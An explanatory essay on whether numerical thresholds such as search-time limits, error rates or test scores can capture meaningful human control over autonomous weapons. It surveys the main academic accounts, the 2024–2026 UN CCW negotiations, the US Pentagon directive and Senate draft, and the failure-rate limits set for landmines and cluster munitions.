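# Can Quantitative Thresholds Capture Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapons?

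## What is meaningful human control, and what would a threshold for it be?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) defines it in nearly the same words. The Congressional Research Service (2025) quotes a similar definition from the US Department of Defense and notes that states have not agreed on an international one. Many older weapons steer themselves. A homing missile, for example, steers toward a target that a person picked before firing. With an autonomous weapon, the person instead picks a place, a time and a kind of target, and the machine's sensors and software determine which object it hits.

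Harpy, an Israeli weapon in service with several air forces, is a clear case. It is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that stays in the air over an area until it finds a target to dive into, in Harpy's case an air-defence radar. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, calls it "fully autonomous" in *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), and the company's product page says crews can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. In Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, the journalist Kelsey Atherton compares it with HARM, a homing missile for the same job. HARM has a range of about 55 miles and detonates about four and a half minutes after launch, while Harpy can search for two and a half hours and cover more than 300 miles. Unlike a HARM crew, which has a particular radar in mind, a Harpy crew may not know whether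 there is a radar in the area.

Many governments and campaigners hold that people must keep meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. Roughly, this means that people keep enough knowledge of, influence over and responsibility for a weapon's use of force. The main difficulty is deciding how much is enough. If measurable quantities such as error rates, response times or test scores could settle that, inspectors and commanders could check whether control was sufficient. Whether they can depends on what meaningful human control means, and there are several views on that.

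### Where the phrase came from

Article 36 is a British campaign group named after the treaty article that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. Its April 2013 paper *Killer Robots* criticised UK policy. Ministers had assured Parliament that weapons would always be under human control, but the Ministry of Defence's doctrine described a drone firing on the basis of its own sensors alone as "only a small technical step" from current practice, and as legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. *Killer Robots* argued that the ministers' promise meant little until somebody specified the kind of control. It called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and listed three requirements. The people who plan an attack must have adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting each target, the aim of the mission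 and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who plan and start the attack must be accountable for what follows.

The group also discussed weapons that already fire at whatever matches a sensor signature, such as ship-mounted anti-missile guns. Their defenders say they are lawful because the operator understands the sensor and controls where, or for how long, it is active. Article 36 complained that the doctrine gave no guidance on how to set those parameters so that together they would ensure control. So Article 36 was asking for something like a threshold from the beginning.

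Article 36 also raised the main objection to a threshold, in a footnote. The law of war forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Article 36 held that nobody can explain at what point the harm becomes excessive, because deciding this takes a moral judgement each time. If that is right, a number might regulate the circumstances of that judgement but could not replace it.

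The phrase spread quickly, partly because it was vague. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) credit it with a "constructive ambiguity" that keeps states talking. Some states use other terms. US policy calls for human judgement, which, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains, does not mean manual control, and the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that several states in the UN talks want "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Ambiguity is less helpful to someone who has to certify a weapon. Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, complains in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) that the 2013 critique used the phrase in two ways, as a duty governing each attack and as a test for banning a whole type of weapon. These uses would call for different thresholds, since a state could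 check a weapon type once, before fielding it, whereas a commander would have to meet a threshold in every attack.

### Three accounts of its content

Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 wrote the fullest early account for diplomats meeting in Geneva in April 2016. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* they begin with two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever. And a person who presses "fire" because a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. From there they set out four elements:

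- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
- a user who is accurately informed about the aim, the machine and the surroundings in which it will work;
- timely decisions by a person, and some way to step in before it is too late;
- accountability to a certain standard.

This account leaves the most room for measurement of those discussed here. Roff and Moyes note that people mostly use the phrase to describe a threshold of necessary control, and they call predictability and reliability "the primary metrics" by which people can tell whether their creations still function as intended. But they do not offer a formula. They argue that good technology cannot ensure control by itself, since control also depends on the user's aims and knowledge of the surroundings. They add that "timely" may mean picoseconds in one setting and days in another, and that the decision about where to draw the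 line "will be political, rather than purely technical".

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took the opposite approach. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) starts from how people control the weapons that armed forces already use without controversy. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on information from sensors and computers. At least 30 countries own defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles under human supervision, without anyone approving each shot. Horowitz and Scharre think that people are in control in both cases. By contrast, they consider control "far from meaningful" when a person fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on.

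Horowitz and Scharre identify three components of control that the pilot has and the button-presser lacks. Operators make informed, conscious decisions. They have sufficient information to ensure that the action is lawful, given what they know of the target, the weapon and the context. Designers, testers and trainers have also made the weapon controllable in the operators' hands. How much information is sufficient to judge lawfulness varies from one engagement to the next, so Horowitz and Scharre reject a proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons, that commanders have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area. They argue that commanders have lacked such awareness since at least the catapult. The argument works against a demand for perfection, but it is weaker as a defence of present practice because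 it depends on today's accepted weapons being under adequate control, which Roff and Moyes list as an open question.

The third account comes from philosophy. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft University of Technology adapt a theory of when people are morally responsible for their actions. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

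Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. For example, a system tracks whether children are present at a target if it would register children when they are there and not when they are absent. A system can give the right answer in a particular case without meeting this requirement. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies and made no mistakes on new photographs, but it was responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

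Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects, and also understands that others may rightly hold them accountable for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail without anyone meaning harm. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine, so nobody meets both requirements.

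Under this account, a highly autonomous weapon can be under control even when no person decides on each attack at the time. The account also makes control harder to measure through testing, since a system could have a perfect test record while tracking the wrong thing. It does allow that in practice "we may need to set a reasonable threshold" for how reliably a system must respond to the world, but gives no value and no method for finding one. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025), Atay Kozlovski, also at Delft, raises the deeper problem that reasons, once weighed against each other, do not always favour a single course of action. Where they don't, it is unclear what a system that tracked them properly would do, and so what a tester should count as a correct response.

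### The parts of a threshold

A threshold is the value of some metric that a weapon, an operator or a mission must meet. A usable threshold needs a quantity, a way to measure it, a cut-off, stated conditions for applying the cut-off, and someone with the authority to set the cut-off. Each of these parts can go wrong separately.

For example, an officer might launch a loitering munition that hunts air-defence radars toward a marked area, with software that ends the search after 30 minutes. The 30-minute figure is invented but realistic. Besides Harpy, IAI sells a smaller loitering munition that can fly for at least 80 minutes and has an optional fully autonomous mode, so a 30-minute window would be a limit somebody chose.

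Search time is ambiguous unless the threshold specifies when the clock starts. If it starts when the seeker switches on, a munition that has already flown for 40 minutes could strike more than an hour after launch and still comply with the threshold. If the worry is that the officer's information goes out of date, the age of that information would be a better quantity to limit than search time.

Thresholds can also be hard to measure. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), considers time limits as a means of control. It asks how anyone would verify that a system beyond communication range had stopped, and whether such systems would be automatically reactivated at the end of each period. Two consecutive 30-minute windows amount to an hour's search unless a person makes a new decision between them.

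The cut-off must be stated together with the conditions in which it applies. Moyes, in Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016), observes that a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small patch of land. A thirty-minute limit is therefore a different standard depending on where the munition flies. Those who might set the cut-off include the parties to a treaty, a defence ministry and the commander on the day, and they have different interests in where it is set.

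The role of a cut-off also depends on whether control comes in degrees. Moyes treats control as something that accumulates. Technology, information, timely action and accountability each add to its extent, and each has a "test of sufficiency" still to be worked out. On that view, a cut-off is a chosen point on a scale, like a speed limit. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which borrows the tracking and tracing conditions for a theory of scientific research, remarks that it is unclear whether the original account of them is all-or-nothing. If it is, a cut-off has to match a boundary that already exists, and a munition just on the wrong side of it would not be under control at all.

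### What the number could measure

The numbers in this debate fall into three groups. Some describe the machine's performance, such as the share of radars it identifies correctly in trials or how often it attacks something else. Others describe the human's performance, such as how fast an operator reacts to a warning or how well an officer can predict what the weapon will do. The rest are limits on use. The ICRC (2022) recommends several such limits, including on the duration, geographical scope and scale of an attack, partly "to enable human judgement and control in relation to a specific attack".

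Limits on use, such as the 30-minute limit, are the easiest to state exactly because someone can set them by order. An error rate has to be estimated from trials, with a margin of uncertainty, and may change when the enemy does something new. But the 30-minute limit is also the furthest from what the three accounts describe. It fixes how long the munition can search, but not how well it recognizes targets or what the officer understood at launch.

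People usually describe what they want from control in qualitative terms, and three recur: understanding, reliability and trust. The officer needs to understand the weapon and its surroundings. Kozlovski asks whether it is enough to know how a system typically behaves or whether one needs expert knowledge of its inner logic, and says that the Delft framework deliberately leaves this vague so that it can fit different settings. Reliability is how often the system does what it is meant to do under stated conditions. Trust is the officer's willingness to depend on the system, and it is useful when it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how well the system performs in the situation at hand. The commanders in the Delft example who overrate their machine trust it too much.

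Reliability is easy to confuse with predictability, which is how well a given person can foresee what the system will do in a given situation, but a system can score high on one and low on the other. A munition that hits every radar of the right type that switches on within its area would be highly reliable, but hard to predict for an officer who doesn't know which radars will switch on or what stands next to them. UNIDIR makes the related point that a system's action may be predictable while its results in a particular environment are surprising.

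### Definition, evidence or minimum condition

Whether numbers can capture meaningful human control depends on which of three roles a number is meant to play. It can define control, so that being in control just means meeting the number. It can be evidence that control is more or less likely. Or it can be a minimum condition, which is necessary for control but does not guarantee it. The 30-minute limit could be proposed in any of these roles, and each would need a different defence.

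A 30-minute limit on search time fails as a definition of control. The munition would count as controlled whenever it searched for 30 minutes or less, even if the officer had no idea what its seeker responds to and launched it because a screen flashed, as in the earlier example of the light bulb and the button. It would count as uncontrolled if it searched for 31 minutes while a well-informed officer watched its video feed, ready to call it off. Nobody in the debate seriously proposes to define control by search time alone. A score that combined many metrics would be a better candidate, but it would face the same kind of test, which is whether anyone would still call it control if the score passed but the operator was ignorant or unaccountable.

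The limit works much better as evidence. Moyes argues that in environments of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer search necessarily mean less control, because people and objects come and go in ways the commander could not anticipate, and because the commander's own intentions may change after launch. The strength of this evidence depends on the setting. Suppose that civilian vehicles enter the search area at random, at an average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that at least one arrives during a search of *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*rt*). In a desert with one vehicle every ten hours, the chance is about 5 per cent for a 30-minute search. On the edge of a town with two vehicles an hour, it is about 63 per cent, and the search would have to be cut to a minute and a half to bring it back to 5 per cent. A 30-minute limit is therefore fairly good evidence in the desert that the officer's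 picture still holds, but hardly any evidence of this near the town.

Researchers have to establish such links by observation, and work on civilian machines offers a partial model. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partially automated driving, examines how behavioural measures relate to drivers' reported experience of meaningful human control. Numbers used as evidence of control need this kind of test. The drivers' reports are also fallible, however, because a driver can feel in control of a car and be wrong.

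As a minimum condition, the limit would work like an eyesight standard for pilots, where failing rules a candidate out but passing doesn't show that the candidate can fly. The 30-minute rule would forbid any longer search, and a shorter one would still have to meet the requirements about information, judgement and accountability. The advantage of this role over the other two is that states could agree on a minimum without first agreeing on what control is. Followers of Roff and Moyes, of Horowitz and Scharre, and of the Delft philosophers might all accept that some searches are too long for any commander to answer for.

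But a minimum is also a strong claim, which one good counterexample can refute. A munition that spends two hours searching an empty stretch of ocean for a type of warship radar that no civilian vessel carries may be under better control than one that spends ten minutes over a port. Horowitz and Scharre would add that states are unlikely to adopt a definition that outlaws weapons they already use without controversy. The natural fix is to set the minimum for stated conditions, such as one limit for open sea and a much tighter one near towns. Whoever sets the figures then has to choose which mistakes to risk. A ten-minute limit would forbid some attacks that the commander understood perfectly well, while a two-hour limit would allow some in which the commander's information was out of date long before the strike. Trials of the munition can help estimate how often each mistake would happen,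 but they can't determine how many of one are worth accepting to avoid the other, and to that extent Roff and Moyes are right that the line is political.

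## What do current rules require?

So far, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the binding rules are those of international humanitarian law, which governs how armed forces fight. It requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive, and to take precautions. These duties apply to a Harpy as they do to a rifle, and none of them sets a numerical threshold.

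The main attempt to add more specific rules is taking place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a meeting of state delegations, spent 2024 to 2026 writing elements of a possible instrument on "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept these elements in a "rolling text" that he revised between rounds of talks. The group adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September 2026. The United States also has its own standard, in a Pentagon directive that some senators want to write into law.

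### The UN draft

The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contains provisions on control that states later removed. Its central paragraph provides that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reported that delegations debated the meaning of this phrase in September 2025. The December text does not define it, but gives an open-ended list of measures that states "should" take.

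| Subject | What states should do under the December 2025 text | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Ensure that those responsible can "adequately" anticipate and control the effects | How accurate their forecast must be |
| Limits on use | Restrict the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Every one of the limits |
| Self-modification | Keep the system from "significantly" changing its mission parameters without a person | How large a change is significant |
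| Stopping | Make the weapon possible to deactivate "in a timely manner", and/or build in self-destruction or self-deactivation | How many seconds or minutes are timely |
| Testing | Test and evaluate, including with realistic simulations | How many trials, and what counts as a pass |
| Training | Train commanders and operators to understand capabilities and limitations | What they must be able to demonstrate |
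| Automation bias (accepting a machine's output without adequate checking) | Prevent and mitigate it "as much as possible" | How much may remain |

The text contains no duration, distance, error rate or test score. The clause on limits comes closest, because it names measurable quantities. A state would comply with that clause if it capped a radar-hunting munition's search at 30 minutes, or even at ten hours, as long as in the ten-hour case the people responsible could still adequately anticipate the effects. Compliance therefore depends on how "adequately" is interpreted, and the text gives no method for applying the word.

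The prohibitions are worded more firmly. One forbids using autonomous weapons whose effects in attack people cannot anticipate and limit "as required by IHL [international humanitarian law] in the circumstances of their use". That makes foresight a condition of lawful use rather than a recommendation, but the standard comes from general law, which also sets no numerical threshold. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, found that the text directs states to maintain judgement and control but does not prohibit weapons that inherently lack them. A commander could therefore breach the standard in a particular attack, but no type of weapon would be unlawful just for failing it.

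A rule can be exact without containing a number. The December text would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects". The ICRC wants to narrow this to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it argues that a civilian bus carrying soldiers becomes a lawful target for a while but may have gone back to carrying civilians by the time a weapon strikes it, whereas a military radar is very unlikely to become a civilian object during a search. An inspector could check compliance with such a rule from the weapon's list of targets, without estimating anything. The July 2026 draft no longer contained the restriction, and the ICRC asked states to restore it.

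The text changed again before its adoption. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes a machine-generated transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, where Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. France listed topics missing from the adopted report, including two that had been in the December text: reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's freedom to change its own mission parameters. It also listed the technical characteristics of tests and evaluations, where one would expect to find a pass mark. Italy welcomed the recognition that people may exercise judgement and control directly or indirectly. Indirect control presumably includes choices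 that designers and planners make in advance, so recognising it lets states present a wider range of practices as compliant.

The adopted report also contains an agreed description of the weapons, which affects what a tester could measure. It covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The international lawyer Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), points out that earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, and that the new wording could cover a loose network. One sensor in such a network may spot the target in one attack and a different sensor in the next, so it may be impossible to say in advance which combination makes up the weapon. An error rate measured in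 trials of one combination may not apply to a different combination in the field.

### The dispute over "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable"

An earlier rolling text called on states to ensure that a weapon's effects are "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". The December 2025 text no longer contains that phrase, but it requires that people can adequately anticipate and control the effects, which preserves something close to predictability. That requirement does not cover reliability, traceability (roughly, whether an investigator can reconstruct how an outcome came about) or explainability (whether somebody can give the reasons for it).

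Human Rights Watch asked states to reinsert the phrase, arguing that these characteristics are "essential to ensuring human control over the use of force is meaningful". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, made a similar argument in its March 2026 statement to the expert group, *Box IV* (2026). It said a person cannot adequately understand a system's effects unless the system has these four characteristics. The coalition suggested moving the phrase to the part of the text on testing and training if states would not restore it to the part on control.

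The chair, In den Bosch, circulated a revised text in June and carried it over into a draft final report in July, as he explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The ICRC working paper describes a paragraph of the July draft, among the measures for a weapon's life cycle, that required all four qualities "with respect to the operation and functioning" of the weapon. The earlier phrase had applied them to the weapon's effects. This makes a large difference for measurement, because engineers can test on a range how often a seeker recognises a radar, but the effects of a strike also depend on who is standing next to the radar at the time. The July wording is therefore easier to attach a metric to, but the metric would cover less of what the commander needs to know.

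When presenting the report that states finally adopted, in den Bosch told the United Nations preparatory meeting that the report's risk-reduction measures are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The chair's summary mentions none of the four words, so it is unclear whether they stayed in the report after the last week of talks.

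Diplomatic objections to such a phrase are part of a wider resistance to detailed rules. Russia told the same meeting that states should decide the specific forms and methods of human control for themselves, and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. That position is hard to reconcile with a common list of qualities that every weapon must have. India called the agreed elements a strong and balanced foundation, and warned that any future framework should not impede legitimate research and development or stigmatise the technology.

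The word "adequately" also leaves open how "explainable" a weapon must be. A modern image-recognition network has millions of adjustable values, and its designers usually cannot fully explain why it classified a particular object as a radar. Requiring a full explanation would rule out most weapons that rely on such networks, while requiring only that the operator can see a label and a confidence score would allow almost any weapon.

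Stop Killer Robots seems to want something near the strict one. In the same statement, it cautioned that realistic simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic systems will behave, and that nobody could reliably test more complex systems this way. On its view, a weapon too complex to test reliably would fail the standard. A government that had invested in such a weapon would more likely argue that its simulations were adequate. Restoring the four words would give the two sides a better list of qualities to debate, but they would still need to agree on how much of each is enough.

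### What the Geneva conference decided

The adopted elements went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which opened on 16 November 2026. By then many states wanted to turn them into a treaty. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, and a year later Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the final report did not reflect all the progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

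The conference ended on 21 November, a day late, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The legal news service Jurist attributes the outcome to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The 128 parties instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to elaborate an instrument. They put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the group finishes drafting.

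Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. They argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the conference. According to Jurist, that count includes states that were only open to negotiating an instrument. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia maintained that existing law already covers the technology, and cited its own earlier paper on balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

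Other governments were between these positions. In the United Nations transcript from September, Switzerland favoured a binding instrument but was open to combining binding and political commitments. France would have accepted a negotiating mandate and was ready to compromise. China asked only for a mandate acceptable to everyone, and India asked only for enough time to continue deliberating. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate negotiating mandate.

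The undecided legal status matters for thresholds because governments may accept exact figures more readily in voluntary guidance, which they can depart from when a figure is inconvenient. In a binding protocol, they would have a stronger reason to keep the wording vague or to insist on a figure too lenient to constrain them. Before the conference, the United States had suggested subgroups on particular legal or technical questions, and France wanted experts to work on the characteristics of tests. Either could be a place to discuss numbers, although neither government proposed a figure in its September statement.

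### The US standard

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...", but it does not specify what level is appropriate. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon.

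The directive is more specific about behaviour and procedure. Testers must show that a weapon functions as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or seek further input from an operator. For example, if an officer intended a munition to search for 30 minutes, it would have to keep to that limit. The Pentagon enforces whatever limit the officer sets but does not judge whether it was a good choice.

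Senior officials decide whether a design meets the standard. Most new autonomous weapons need the approval of two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development begins, and approval at the same level again before fielding. The directive exempts some kinds of weapon, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. In effect, the directive uses a procedure where another regulator might have used a threshold. This makes particular officials answerable for the decision and lets them consider factors that no metric covers. But outsiders cannot check how the officials reached their decision, or whether a later panel would approve the same weapon.

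The directive was still the governing policy on 10 June 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence policy bill that would put the directive's main requirements into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the directive's key phrase has lacked a clear definition, and the committee tried to clarify it by requiring specific features. Under the draft, people must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end an attack and take manual control through fail-safe mechanisms. Controllers must receive "adequate" monitoring data, and the military must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would also write the existing review process into law. It largely followed a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, whose language the committee's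 Republican majority accepted into the base text. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

An inspector could check most of these requirements with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a weapon has a way for its operator to end an attack. But the operator who fires whenever a light comes on could have a working abort switch and still not know when to use it. For performance, the draft again uses words of degree. The Pentagon's office for operational testing would have to ensure that weapons are "sufficiently robust to minimize failures", at a time when the Pentagon had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. One absolute rule would prohibit the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

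The committee draft's most useful provision for setting thresholds may be the one that would create a repository for data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the military also recorded how often it used each weapon, analysts could calculate failure rates in the field and compare them with those from trials. However, the draft is not binding until both houses of Congress pass it and the president signs it.

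### Why states leave the standard open

Few people in these talks have proposed numbers, so governments rarely argue against numbers as such. They defend flexibility instead. The most developed defence is the American explanation of "appropriate", which is a good argument against one figure for all circumstances. It does not show that states couldn't agree on separate figures for open sea, desert and towns.

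Some of the reasons concern sovereignty and security. India told the September meeting that states live in "different security realities" and that rules must take everyone's concerns into account. Russia wants each state to choose its own methods of control. A common threshold would take that choice away from national authorities, so even a well-chosen figure would have a drawback for these governments.

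States also worry that fixed rules will go out of date. India said that the technology is evolving rapidly and the rules should keep pace, and in den Bosch hoped that the agreed description of the weapons would "withstand the test of time". An error rate that is impressive in 2026 may be poor by 2030. This is a good reason to keep figures out of a treaty that can only be amended by consensus, but a much weaker reason to keep them out of a technical annex that states review every few years.

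The consensus rule favours vague wording. According to EJIL: Talk!, in den Bosch defended the new description of the weapons by saying that it avoided terms delegations might understand differently. Sari doubts that the new terms mean the same as the old ones, and expects the unresolved questions to return in any future negotiation. Governments would find it harder to leave a disagreement over a number unresolved in this way, because they would know that they disagreed.

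Leaving the standard open is a problem because states can apply it very differently. Suppose that two states each field a munition that searches for and attacks air-defence radars. State A limits each search to 30 minutes over an area that its drones photographed that morning. It keeps a radio link for calling off the attack, has tested the seeker in several hundred live and simulated runs against decoys, and requires officers to pass an exam on how the munition behaves. State B allows six-hour searches over an area a hundred kilometres wide. It has no radio link, relies on a self-destruct timer, has tested the seeker only in simulation, and trains its officers in an afternoon.

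Both states can claim to follow the December 2025 text. Each limits how long and where its weapon operates, and each trains its officers. The "and/or" in the clause on stopping allows a self-destruct mechanism in place of a way to deactivate the weapon. The clause on testing mentions simulations and sets no minimum number of live trials. State B will say that its commanders can adequately anticipate the effects, and nothing in the text would let State A prove otherwise. The directive's standard would have the same weakness if two countries adopted it, since each country's own panel of senior officials would decide what is appropriate.

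States may have good reasons for different practices. State B may fight over open ocean, where six hours is reasonable, while State A may fight near cities. But an outsider can't tell whether a difference is justified by the circumstances or results from carelessness. Austria raised this concern at the September meeting, saying that a myriad of national approaches and interpretations could undermine international law.

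A common threshold would help only if states also agreed on how to measure performance against it. If State A and State B both had to show that their seekers misidentify fewer than one object in a hundred, State B could still choose easy objects for its simulations. A more modest remedy is for governments to tell each other how they put the rules into practice, which both the United States and India support in some form. If they disclosed search times, numbers of trials and error rates, others could at least ask why State B's figures differ so much from State A's. The December text encourages such exchanges on legal reviews, but makes them voluntary and subject to national security and commercial secrecy, so a government could cite either to withhold the figures needed for this comparison.

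## Have numerical thresholds worked for other weapons?

Landmines already have numerical limits, set by a protocol to the same convention under which states are negotiating over autonomous weapons. A similar limit, a maximum failure rate of 1%, was a prominent proposal for regulating cluster munitions. Mines and cluster bomblets are much simpler than a radar-hunting drone, so if inspectors cannot establish whether these weapons meet their limits, they will probably find it harder with more complicated ones.

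### The figures for mines

Artillery and aircraft can scatter anti-personnel mines over ground their own side does not hold. Nobody can fence or guard such a minefield, so civilians may walk into it long after the fighting has moved on. States addressed this when they revised the convention's rules on mines. The technical annex to *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, allows no more than 10% of activated mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days of landing. It also requires each mine to have a back-up that disables it by exhausting a vital part such as a battery. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

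Suppose an army scatters 10,000 of these mines and all of them activate. At least 9,000 must self-destruct by day 30, and no more than ten may still work by day 120. If 1,000 mines fail to self-destruct, the most allowed, the back-up must disable at least 990 of them, or 99%. The back-up can be less reliable if the self-destruct mechanism is more reliable. For example, if only 100 mines fail to self-destruct, the back-up must disable at least 90 of them, or 90%.

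The back-up has to achieve its rate among mines whose other mechanism has already failed. A factory test on mines without defects would not establish that, since a single defect might affect both mechanisms. The 990 disabled mines still contain explosive, so a clearance team would have to treat each one as if it might be among the ten.

The Protocol also treats its failure rates as a substitute for human monitoring. An army that lays anti-personnel mines by hand may ignore the rates if it marks and fences the area, has soldiers monitor it to keep civilians out, and clears the mines before it leaves. A threshold for autonomous weapons might similarly limit what the machine may do when nobody is supervising it. The Protocol sets no failure rate for scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need an "effective" self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism only "to the extent feasible".

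States could therefore agree on exact figures, but not on how to check that mines met them. The annex requires that mines be "designed and constructed so that" they meet the rates, but it does not specify how many mines to test, in what soil or at what temperature. Governments report each year on the steps they have taken to meet the technical requirements and undertake to consult each other about problems, but there are no inspectors. A state could also put off compliance for up to nine years for mines it had already produced.

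Another threshold in the same annex is much easier to verify. Anti-personnel mines must produce a detector signal at least as strong as that from eight grams of iron. An inspector with one mine and a suitable detector can test this in a few minutes, whereas a failure rate describes a whole population of mines and can't be measured until 120 days have passed.

The Protocol requires armies to record the number and type of mines they scatter, the date, and the self-destruction times. An investigator with those records could search the area after four months and estimate what fraction had failed, but the Protocol doesn't assign anyone to do this. Many states have since banned anti-personnel mines altogether under a 1997 treaty, so the failure rates now matter mainly for states outside the ban.

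### The one per cent standard

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosives called submunitions. Those that fail to explode, called duds, can kill people years later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019), some manufacturers put the failure rate at 2% to 5%, while mine clearance specialists put it at 10% to 30%.

In 2007 Norway and other states began negotiating a treaty to ban cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians". Some governments wanted to exempt bomblets with a self-destruct mechanism or a failure rate below a fixed maximum, such as 1%. It is not clear why the figure should be 1%. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) cites Richard Moyes, who was then at the campaign group Landmine Action and was later Roff's co-author on meaningful human control. Moyes suspected that producers and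 users had chosen 1% because it was the lowest rate they could reasonably reach in tests, without considering how it related to civilian harm.

The Pentagon adopted the same figure in June 2008. After 2018, US forces were to use only cluster munitions that left less than 1% of their submunitions unexploded, with no waivers allowed. When Britain and Australia asked who would verify the rate, the US State Department's *Q&A on New DoD Cluster Munitions Policy* (2008) answered that each armed service would check its own weapons, including after use in combat. Congress had already applied a 1% limit to exports. That limit ruled out all but one American cluster munition in 2011, according to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Guidance on the Sale of Cluster Munitions* (2011).

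In November 2017, a year before the deadline, the Pentagon reversed its policy on the use of cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch pointed out that the old rule would have removed all but a tiny fraction of the stockpile from service. Replacements were also scarce, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Undoes Cluster Munitions Ban* reported that the last American maker of munitions said to meet the standard had stopped producing them in 2016. Ryan Boone, an analyst quoted in the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Pentagon Eases Restrictions on Cluster Munitions*, defended the change as a way to avoid a "self-imposed capability gap" while the services developed better weapons. The new policy let commanders use the old munitions in extreme situations and set no date for retiring them. The 1% limit still applied to new purchases, but a munition could also qualify by having "advanced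 features" that reduce the risk from duds.

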